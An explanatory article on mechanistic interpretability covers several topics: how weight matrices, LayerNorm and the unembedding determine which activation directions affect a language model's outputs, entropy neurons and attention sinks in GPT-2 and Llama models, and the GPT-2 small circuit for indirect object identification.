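# Which activation directions in a neural network causally affect its outputs

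## How weight matrices decide which activation directions are passed on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. It turns an input into an output in a series of steps, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for many experiments, the main activations have 768 entries.

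A list of 768 numbers is a vector, an arrow from the origin in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one, and an activation's value along a direction is the dot product of the two, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If this value is high whenever the input is in French and low otherwise, the direction carries information about language. Whether the network uses that information depends on the later layers, whose outputs change with the activation's value along some directions but not others.

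Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, assumes that concepts correspond to activation directions. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for a weak version, which holds that some concepts correspond to directions. They also list counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do.

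### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Most later work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each component of the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds a vector back to the stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that components have added so far. Information stays in the stream until a component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this.

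Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the other position gets. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.

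A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Its up-projection W_up expands the stream vector, typically to four times its length. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, one at a time, and the down-projection W_down brings the result back to the size of the stream. In symbols, the MLP adds

W_down σ(W_up h + b₁) + b₂

to the stream, where h is the stream vector and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-2 has a smoothed version called GELU.

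Before each component reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

The last steps in GPT-2, as *VISIT* (2023) describes them, are a final LayerNorm and multiplication by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has a row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one score, called a logit, per token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. A token whose logit is 3.5 higher than another's is about 33 times as probable, and adding 3.5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

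### What a matrix reads and what it discards

Each entry of the product Wh is the dot product of h with one row of W. So the output depends on h only through those dot products, and a vector perpendicular to every row contributes nothing. All such vectors together make up the null space of W, also called its kernel. The row space is the span of the rows, that is, everything one can build by scaling the rows and adding them up. The two spaces are perpendicular, and any h splits in exactly one way into a part in each:

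h = h_row + h_null, and therefore Wh = W h_row + 0 = W h_row.

The row part of h is W⁺Wh, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the closest substitute for an inverse when W has none. The matrix W⁺W is a projector, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the row space of W and removes the rest.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), and let h = (3, 1, 1). Then Wh = (3 + 1, 2) = (4, 2). The projector W⁺W has the rows (½, 0, ½), (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½). It maps h to h_row = (2, 1, 2), leaving h_null = (1, 0, −1). Multiplying h_row by W gives (2 + 2, 2) = (4, 2), the same output as Wh. Adding 100 h_null to h gives (103, 1, −99), which W also maps to (4, 2).

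Changing either the first or the third entry of h alone changes the output here. Only a particular combination of the two has no effect, and inspecting the entries one by one would never reveal it. For image networks, *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis* (2024) calls the row space the "signal space" and the null space the "rejected signal space", which is made up of images that have no effect on the output.

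While the row space concerns a matrix's inputs, the column space is the set of its possible outputs. It is the span of the columns, since Wh is always a sum of columns weighted by the entries of h. In the example, the column space is the entire plane, so W can produce any pair of numbers. Its transpose Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, takes a pair (a, b) to (a, 2b, a). It responds to every input direction, but its outputs never have a component along (1, 0, −1). Interpretability researchers accordingly say that a component reads directions in the row spaces of its input matrices and writes directions in the column space of its output matrix, and these two sets of directions can differ.

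The shape of a matrix sets a minimum on how much it discards. A matrix with m rows has a row space of at most m dimensions, so if its inputs have n dimensions and n is larger than m, its null space has at least n − m dimensions. The down-projection in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream entries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that its null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so the null space has exactly 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The neurons affect the model's output only through this matrix, so variation along those directions cannot change the output on any input. On average, a random direction among the neuron activations has three quarters of its squared length in this null space.

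In GPT-2 small, each attention head's query, key and value matrices have 64 rows for 768 inputs, so each matrix maps a subspace of at least 704 dimensions of the residual stream to zero. The MLP up-projection has 3,072 rows for the same 768 inputs, so its shape does not force it to discard anything.

### From all-or-nothing to a scale of gains

The split into row space and null space is too blunt for most matrices that come out of training, because their entries are rarely arranged so neatly that a direction gets exactly zero response. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a graded version. It factors any matrix into perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and a gain σᵢ, zero or positive, that links each pair. Multiplying h by W then amounts to measuring h along each input direction, multiplying by the gain, and laying the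 result out along the matching output direction:

Wh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

For the small matrix above, the direction (0, 1, 0) has gain 2, (1, 0, 1)/√2 has gain √2, and (1, 0, −1)/√2 has gain 0. Dividing by √2 gives the directions length one. The direction with gain 0 spans the null space, and the other two span the row space. Large trained matrices usually have a range of gains, some of them very small, and researchers call the span of the weakest input directions the effective null space. The cutoff for counting a direction as weak is a judgement. How much a direction contributes depends on the size of the activation along it as well as the gain, so a gain of 0.01 on a value of 1,000 contributes as much as a gain of 1 on a value of 10.

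Transformers do contain values that large. A few entries in the residual stream grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest and stay that way through nearly the whole network, although any later component could in principle subtract them. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) investigated why these values persist in three Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B. In the largest Llama, with 2.56 billion parameters, five entries qualified as massive, and the largest value was about 3,900. The length of a column in a reading matrix measures how strongly the matrix responds to the matching entry of the stream. For each entry, they divided that column's squared length by the average across columns, then converted the ratio into a score of 1/(1 + ratio), so that 0.5 means an average response and 1 means none.

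The typical massive entry scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on the value matrices of the attention heads, at the layer where each entry scored highest. The corresponding scores on the matrices that write to the stream were 0.49 to 0.51. The components thus keep adding to these entries but respond to them only weakly, and do not correct them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness, but the term is too strong, because a score of 0.78 corresponds to a column a little over half the usual length, so these entries are far from the matrices' null space. Still, in all four models, nearly every massive entry scored higher on the value matrices than nearly every ordinary entry.

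They also trained a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama with the value matrices forced to be orthogonal, which rules out a null space. The massive entries shrank but did not disappear, and the weak reading became more pronounced in other components, such as the MLPs. This suggests that training favours the arrangement. It also shows why a finding about one matrix is weak evidence about the whole model until the others have been checked.

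### From one matrix to a whole network

When two matrices act in sequence, the null space of their product includes the null space of the first and may be larger, because the second can discard part of what the first let through. For example, if the small matrix W feeds into a matrix with the single row (1, −2), W's output (4, 2) for h = (3, 1, 1) becomes 4 − 4 = 0. The product therefore sends h to zero, although W passed on most of it. The combined matrix is (1, −4, 1), and its null space has two dimensions, while that of W has one. Elhage and colleagues apply the same multiplication to distant layers of a transformer. They multiply the matrix with which one layer writes to the residual stream by the matrix with which a later layer reads from it, and call the product "virtual weights". It describes the extent to which the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

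The residual stream counteracts this loss. A component that adds its result to the stream turns h into h + f(h), and the route that carries h around the component is called a skip connection. If f ignores a direction, changing h along that direction leaves f(h) unchanged, so the full change appears in the sum. This holds even if the component writes along that direction, because it adds the same amount with or without the change. An eleventh layer can therefore read a direction that the previous ten ignored. A direction in the stream is causally disconnected, meaning that no change along it can affect the output, only if every later component and the unembedding ignore it. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for neurons inside an MLP, whose activations pass through a single matrix. The shared stream also lets researchers analyse a direction across the whole stream even if they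 found it from the activations at one particular layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes.

When a neuron is nonlinear, which directions affect its output depends on the current activation and on how far it moves. For example, take a neuron that computes max(0, h₁ + h₃ − 5). At h = (3, 1, 1), the sum inside is −1, so the neuron outputs 0, and a small step in any direction leaves the output at 0. A step of 2 along the first entry raises it to 1. At h = (6, 1, 1), the sum is 2, so even a tiny step along the first entry changes the output.

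LayerNorm divides an activation vector by the spread of its entries, so a large addition along a direction that the next matrix maps to zero still shrinks the rest of that matrix's input. Makelov and colleagues still treat LayerNorm as approximately linear, on the grounds that the spread differs little between ordinary inputs in a trained model. This is reasonable for ordinary inputs but less reliable when an experimenter adds a vector several times the normal length.

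The usual tool for the nonlinear case is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of some later quantity z with respect to h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which zᵢ changes as hⱼ changes. Write J for the Jacobian at the current activation. A small change δ then gives

z(h + δ) ≈ z(h) + Jδ.

Like any matrix, J has a row space, a null space and singular values, but they apply only near the activation where J was computed. For the neuron above, J is (0, 0, 0) at the first activation and (1, 0, 1) at the second.

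*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) extends this calculation to the output probabilities. The Jacobian from an activation to the logits gives the change in each logit, the derivative of softmax converts that into a change in each token's probability, and a weighting over tokens selects those that express a given concept. Multiplying the three together gives a single vector in activation space. Its dot product with any small change in the activation shows how much that change promotes or suppresses the concept. The paper also computes Jacobians to the logits at later positions, because some activations hardly influence the next token but do influence later ones. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader notion, the behavioural null space, which applies to larger changes and whole sets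 of inputs and covers all later layers at once.

Neuroscientists used the same split before interpretability researchers did. Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex are active well before the muscles move. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) fitted a matrix from cortical activity to muscle activity during reaching movements, then applied it to cortical activity from the delay before the movement. The preparatory changes largely cancelled out, so they lay mostly along "output-null" dimensions, while activity during the movement lay along "output-potent" ones. In a commentary with the same title, Lebedev (2017) objected that a fitted matrix captures correlations and may not match any real connections between cells. He also suspected that requiring the monkeys to keep their eyes still during the delay had affected the result. The objection about connections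 doesn't apply to an artificial network, because a researcher who has the model has its actual weights.

### Testing whether a direction explains behaviour

The weights alone can't show that a model uses a direction for a particular purpose. Suppose someone proposes that a direction carries whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and that the model relies on it to choose between "is" and "are". Three conditions must hold. First, the activation's value along the direction must vary with the subject's number on natural inputs, meaning those the model meets without any intervention. Second, changing that value must affect the output. Third, the change must shift the output the right way, towards "are" for a plural, rather than merely disturb the text. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can vary with a concept and still lie entirely in a null space. Conversely, a dormant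 direction hardly varies on natural inputs but would change the output if the activation were moved along it. Researchers have four main tools for checking these conditions, but none checks all three.

A probe tests whether activations vary with a property. The researcher collects activations for labelled inputs and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe computes w·h + b for each activation vector h and classifies by the sign, so w, scaled to length one, gives a direction. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information. But the probe's weights need not resemble the model's. If the subject's grammatical number determined the value along (1, 0, −1) in the small example, a probe could classify perfectly while W discarded everything the probe relied on. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*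 (2024) concludes more generally that analysis of activations alone cannot support strong causal claims about a model.

Ablation removes something from the model and measures how the output changes. To ablate a direction v of length one, a researcher can replace the activation h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the value along v to zero. For a whole component, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares replacing the activation with zeros, the average activation, random noise, or the activation from another input. Zeros are the easiest to insert but typically give the network a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Inserting the average activation is not the same as inserting many real activations in turn and averaging their effects. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score, equal to 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it, and advise comparing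 it with the score from ablating random components of the same size. A low score is hard to interpret because later components can compensate for a missing one, which was the main finding of *The Hydra Effect*. The output may therefore change little even though the ablated part normally contributes to it.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with landmarks. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching can also act on one direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. Let act_A and act_B be the activations on inputs A and B, and let p_A and p_B be their values along a unit vector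 v. Patching from A into B along v gives

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

In the small example, let act_B = (3, 1, 1) and act_A = (1, 1, 1), so that W returns (4, 2) for B and (2, 2) for A. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 changes act_B to (2, 1, 0), and the output becomes (2, 2), the same as for A. Patching along (1, 0, −1)/√2 instead changes act_B to (2, 1, 2), which moves the activation the same distance but leaves the output at (4, 2).

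Researchers often pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, with a corrupted one, on which it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The guide recommends patching over ablation in most situations. It also recommends using at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because most effects of patching add up in the logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

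Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is often the mean activation on inputs that show a behaviour minus the mean on matched inputs that do not. Comparing prompts that a chat model refuses with prompts that it answers gives a "refusal vector", and interventions along such vectors can strongly change how often a model refuses. Because the experimenter picks both the vector and its length, steering can give activations values they never take on natural inputs. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but it does not show whether the model varies along that direction when it produces the behaviour without intervention. Barez and colleagues add that the intervention may alter several features at once, or produce the expected output through a pathway the experimenter did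 not intend to test.

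## Directions that the unembedding of GPT-2 and Llama 2 almost ignores

In GPT-2 small and Llama 2, activity along some directions of the residual stream barely affects the logits through the unembedding matrix, yet blocking it worsens the models' predictions. No later component can use what the unembedding discards, but by that point the activity has already acted through attention heads in the middle layers and the final LayerNorm.

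### Directions with exactly no effect

Softmax ignores a constant c added to every logit ℓᵢ, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number:

e^(ℓᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ + c) = e^c e^(ℓᵢ) / (e^c Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ)) = e^(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ).

Moving the residual stream along a direction that raises all logits equally does not change the probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, whose unembedding rows are (1, 5), (0, 5) and (−1, 5). Moving the stream one unit along (0, 1) adds 5 to every logit. The singular value decomposition gives this direction a gain of 8.7, against 1.4 for (1, 0), yet only (1, 0) affects the probabilities. To keep directions like (0, 1) from getting a high gain, researchers usually subtract the average row from every row before they compute the singular values. The rows in this example then become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), and the gain of (0, 1)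 drops to zero.

LayerNorm also ignores the direction that adds the same number to every entry of the stream, because it subtracts the entries' average. Every component of GPT-2 and the unembedding read the stream through a LayerNorm, so this direction is causally disconnected in the strict sense. Llama models have no such direction because they use RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average.

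### A dozen weak directions in GPT-2 small

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 small's unembedding has an effective null space, made up of about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits. The matrix's singular values drop sharply to near zero around index 755. Its shape does not force it to discard any directions, since it has 50,257 rows for 768 inputs.

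Dropout may be part of the cause. This training technique randomly sets some activations to zero, which encourages the model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding of the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

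Some neurons in the last MLP layer write almost entirely into this space. Katz and Belinkov had noticed them in *VISIT* and guessed that they add a constant to the stream. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found them again, showed that turning them up changes the entropy of the output more than turning up other neurons does, and named them entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so a model with high entropy is unsure of the next token.)

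To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each last-layer neuron's output vector by the unembedding and measured how much the resulting effect on the logits varied across tokens. An entropy neuron has a long output vector but adds almost the same amount to every token's logit, which barely changes the softmax output. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them despite having little direct effect on the output probabilities is probably useful in some other way.

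### How a longer vector lowers confidence

The final LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the stream vector h, then divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the mean-subtracted vector. If a neuron lengthens h by adding a vector n that the unembedding ignores, the division therefore shrinks every logit by the same factor.

If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of about 0.87. If n doubles the length of the vector, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to about 0.67. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

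To double the vector's length, an n perpendicular to h must be about 1.7 times as long as h. Smaller additions have more effect when the stream already has a large component along the ignored direction. Suppose a vector has 3 units along a direction the unembedding reads and none along one it ignores. Adding 1 unit along the ignored direction raises the length from 3 to 3.16 and shrinks the logits by 5%. If the vector already had 4 units along the ignored direction, the same addition would raise the length from 5 to 5.83 and shrink the logits by 14%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the weakest unembedding directions hold a substantial part of the stream's length, so real models seem closer to the second case. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction to the existing component shortens the vector and makes the model more confident.

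### Testing the route through LayerNorm

To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss, which is the negative log probability of the token that came next. They ran this ablation in two ways. In the first, LayerNorm computed a new scale from the changed stream, which gave the neuron's total effect. In the second, they kept the scale from the original run so that the neuron could act only through the logits, which gave its direct effect. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text.

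The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, and for some it was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the effective null space also depended most on LayerNorm.

Llama 2 7B has a similar group of neurons, which write mostly to the weakest 40 of its unembedding's 4,096 directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating them changed the entropy a lot but rarely changed the top token. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. These percentages are rough, because they compare averages of absolute changes, and a direct effect can partly cancel an effect through LayerNorm's scale. Even so, most of the effect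 in Pythia and Gemma seems to reach the logits directly.

Removing LayerNorm altogether is a more drastic test. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The final models predicted text almost as well as the originals, with losses 0.03 to 0.1 higher on a filtered test set.

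Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. In a control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms, ablating them still had an effect, though a smaller one. This is strong evidence that the neurons work through the LayerNorm scale in GPT-2.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the disabled neurons explain all of the overconfidence, since removing LayerNorm also changes the inputs of every other component.

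### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. Normally, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a very high probability after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

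The neuron's effect is clearer on repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the first occurrence and copy what came next, and the model becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens written twice in a row. During the repeat, the neuron's activation rose to about 9. Capping it at its average from the first pass cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. With repeated phrases in natural text, the reduction was at most 20%.

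Forcing the main induction head to attend only to the first token stopped it from copying and reduced the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. This case therefore meets all three conditions from the previous section: the activation varies on natural inputs, changing it affects the output, and the change goes in the expected direction.

If entropy neurons suppress copying, they might also affect a model's answer when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from stored knowledge, or give some other answer. They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of 12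 neurons.

Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating almost any random set of neurons, and most of the changes were towards copying. But few answers changed source. Of the answers that had come from stored knowledge, 99.5% still did, and 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The clearest shift was among answers that had matched neither source, where 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random sets. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, ablating the entropy neurons caused more changes in total than ablating 91% and 92.5% of random sets, respectively, which is weak evidence.

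LayerNorm alone cannot have caused these switches, at least in Llama-3-8B, where the same experiment also produced some. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, and dividing all logits by the same number never changes which token that is. Llama also adds no constants after the division that could alter the order. So the ablated neurons must also have had some direct effect on the logits. The experiment shows that entropy neurons slightly discourage copying, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues described.

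Tighidet and colleagues also found that a long output vector does not reliably identify an entropy neuron. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write to the weakest directions have shorter output vectors than other neurons. *Dense SAE Latents* examined directions from a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary of activation directions. Some of those aligned with the weakest unembedding directions changed the entropy far more than random directions did, and freezing the RMSNorm scale reduced their effect. Others had almost no effect on entropy.

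Most of these experiments used models that had only been pretrained, but chat models probably have the same entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared several models before and after they were trained to be assistants, and found that each model's entropy neurons before and after largely overlapped and had very similar weights.

### Spectral filters and attention sinks

Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, so their output passes only through LayerNorm before the unembedding. Earlier components can use the same directions in more ways. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied these directions in the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda initially hypothesized that a model might store long-range information along the weakest unembedding directions, where it would not disturb next-token prediction.

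Cancedda sorted the unembedding's input directions by singular value and divided them into 20 equal bands, each with 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. A spectral filter keeps some bands of an activation and removes the rest. Cancedda applied such filters to the output of one MLP at a time, or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts.

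Removing the weakest band harms the model's predictions, which suggests that the band holds more than noise. When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the weakest 5% of directions through. Filters that removed random directions did less damage. When a tenth of the directions were filtered out of the stream after layer 3, the model responded to a prompt about bear watching in Alaska with strings of single letters and numbers.

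The damage came from the loss of attention sinks. An attention head's weights come from a softmax, so they sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to the head. An attention sink is a token that absorbs this surplus attention. It is usually the special token that marks the beginning of the text, and heads copy little from it that would affect the prediction.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the layer-3 MLP creates the sink. It adds a very long vector to the residual stream at the first position, almost entirely along the weakest unembedding directions. This vector causes later heads to attend to the first token. The vector stays in the stream until other components erase it in the last few layers. The sink forms in layer 1 of the 7-billion-parameter model and in layers 2 and 8 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

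A swap experiment supports this explanation. Cancedda replaced the filtered part of the stream with the same part from another text at the same position, rather than deleting it. Every text begins with the same special token, and the stream at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the swap left the first position unchanged and disrupted all the others. Restoring the weakest band then no longer brought a sudden improvement in the loss. The sudden improvement returned when Cancedda filtered only the first position, so most of the harm from removing the weakest band came from that position.

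Cancedda then built filters that kept the weakest band and removed the bands just above it. Removing a quarter of all directions this way after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. This is a modest increase for so many directions, although the typical probability of the correct token still fell by about a quarter. The model therefore depended on the directions that the unembedding responds to least, but could do without many that have a stronger effect on the unembedding's output.

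Newer models also have unusually long vectors at the first position. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the norm at the first position peaks at about 310 times the norm at other positions in Llama-3.1-8B, and at 11 times in Gemma-3-12B. This replicates only part of the finding, because it does not establish that the vectors lie along directions that the unembedding almost ignores.

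The length of the first token's vector may also matter less than it seems. In GPT-2 Medium, its norm grows from about 500 to 3,600, but in the version without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues found that 45% of heads in that version still gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 55% in the original, so most sinks do not need an extremely long vector.

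### The weakest directions in newer models

So far, the weakest directions have mattered because of what happens before the unembedding. They can also matter at the unembedding itself, because a small change in the logits can be important if it affects the right tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models.

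For each of 1,024 documents, Xu took the final stream vector and replaced its component in the weakest 5% of directions with the average from other documents. Xu kept the normalisation scale frozen, which ruled out the mechanism behind entropy neurons, and compared the results with those of same-length changes in random subspaces. Replacing the weakest component moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the model's top token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

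This happens because a singular value weights all tokens equally, although most of them have almost no chance of coming next. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice may be between "cup" and "glass". If the rows for these two words differ along a direction where the other rows are nearly equal, that direction has a small singular value but can still determine the prediction. Xu found that the weakest 5% of directions held several times 5% of the squared difference between the rows of the two leading tokens. The harm to the median document was little or no greater than that from random changes, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

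This result is compatible with the findings on GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues studied about a dozen directions, 1.6% of the total, whose singular values lie below a sharp drop. In Xu's models, the singular values decline smoothly into the weakest 5%, where their average square is still 31 to 41% of the average over all directions. Calling this band a null space is therefore misleading, except for a few directions in the Qwen models. A direct effect in Pythia also fits the earlier estimate that LayerNorm explains less than half of what Pythia's entropy neurons do.

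Xu's measurements also count against the method in *HARP* (2025), which tries to detect a model's false statements from its activity in the weakest unembedding directions. *HARP* treats these directions as a "reasoning subspace" that the unembedding filters out, partly because removing them in one test left the top-ranked tokens in place. When Xu repeated the removal on web text in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% for random removals of the same length. The two tests used different prompts and scoring. Activity in this subspace could still help detect false statements, but not because the unembedding ignores it.

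Editing a model's weights produces a similar but smaller effect. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, weakened what the attention and MLP layers of Pythia-410M could write along chosen directions, then measured the log probability of target words. Weakening a direction built from the target words' own unembedding rows lowered the log probability by about 4 nats. Equally large edits along the 50 weakest directions changed it by 0.04 to 0.15 nats on average, and one of these edits changed it by as much as 1.0. Edits along random directions changed it by 0.02 to 0.03 nats.

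### What direct logit attribution misses

Direct logit attribution is a common method for measuring how much each component contributed to a prediction. The final residual stream is the sum of all components' outputs, so the method multiplies each output by the unembedding separately to get that component's contribution to every logit. It keeps the LayerNorm scale fixed at its value from the original run so that the contributions add up.

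With that scale fixed, direct logit attribution misses the effect of entropy neurons. In the earlier example, an active neuron doubled the length of the stream vector, which reduced the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0). Direct logit attribution assigns (2, 1, 0) to the other components and (0, 0, 0) to the neuron, even though removing the neuron would raise the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

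The error also occurs for attention heads. Baroni and colleagues calculated how much every attention head in GPT-2 small contributed to the logit of the correct token. They then subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed LayerNorm's scale, and measured how much the logit changed. On average, the calculated contribution differed from the measured change by 49% of the size of the measured change. In the version of the model without LayerNorm, the two matched exactly.

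The method is more reliable for identifying which of two tokens a component favours. If two logits are 4.0 and 3.9, halving both changes the gap between them by only 0.05. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) measured which direction of small change in the final stream most increases the gap between two candidate tokens, first with the normalisation scale free to change and then with it frozen. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the two directions were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9998. Freezing the scale therefore mostly hides effects on confidence and barely affects the comparison between two close candidates.

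Direct logit attribution misses attention sinks for a different reason. The layer-3 MLP in Llama 2 13B writes its long vector at the first position, and later heads attend to that position when they process other tokens. The vector has no direct path to the logits at those other positions, so the method attributes no part of those logits to it, even though filtering the MLP's output severely degrades the predictions.

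## How attention heads in GPT-2 small select the directions they read

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream is read by 144 attention heads as well as the unembedding. A head's query, key and value matrices each read only a small subspace of the stream. Most research on which directions these heads read has used a single task, because researchers already know which heads matter for it.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

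In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of them, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a success rate of about 80%, presumably because it requires the right name to have the highest logit of all tokens.

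To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the copy, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits or to the queries of particular later heads. If the logit difference fell sharply, they concluded that the route normally carries information the task requires. Working backwards from the logits, they found a circuit of 26 heads.

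Heads are labeled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from the last token to earlier names and copy the name they attend to. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affect which name they copy. The S stands for the subject, "John". The S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and write a signal that changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". This signal depends on the output of earlier heads, including duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first.

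The signal encodes both the name to avoid and its position, and position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues traced the position part by patching the earlier heads' outputs. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

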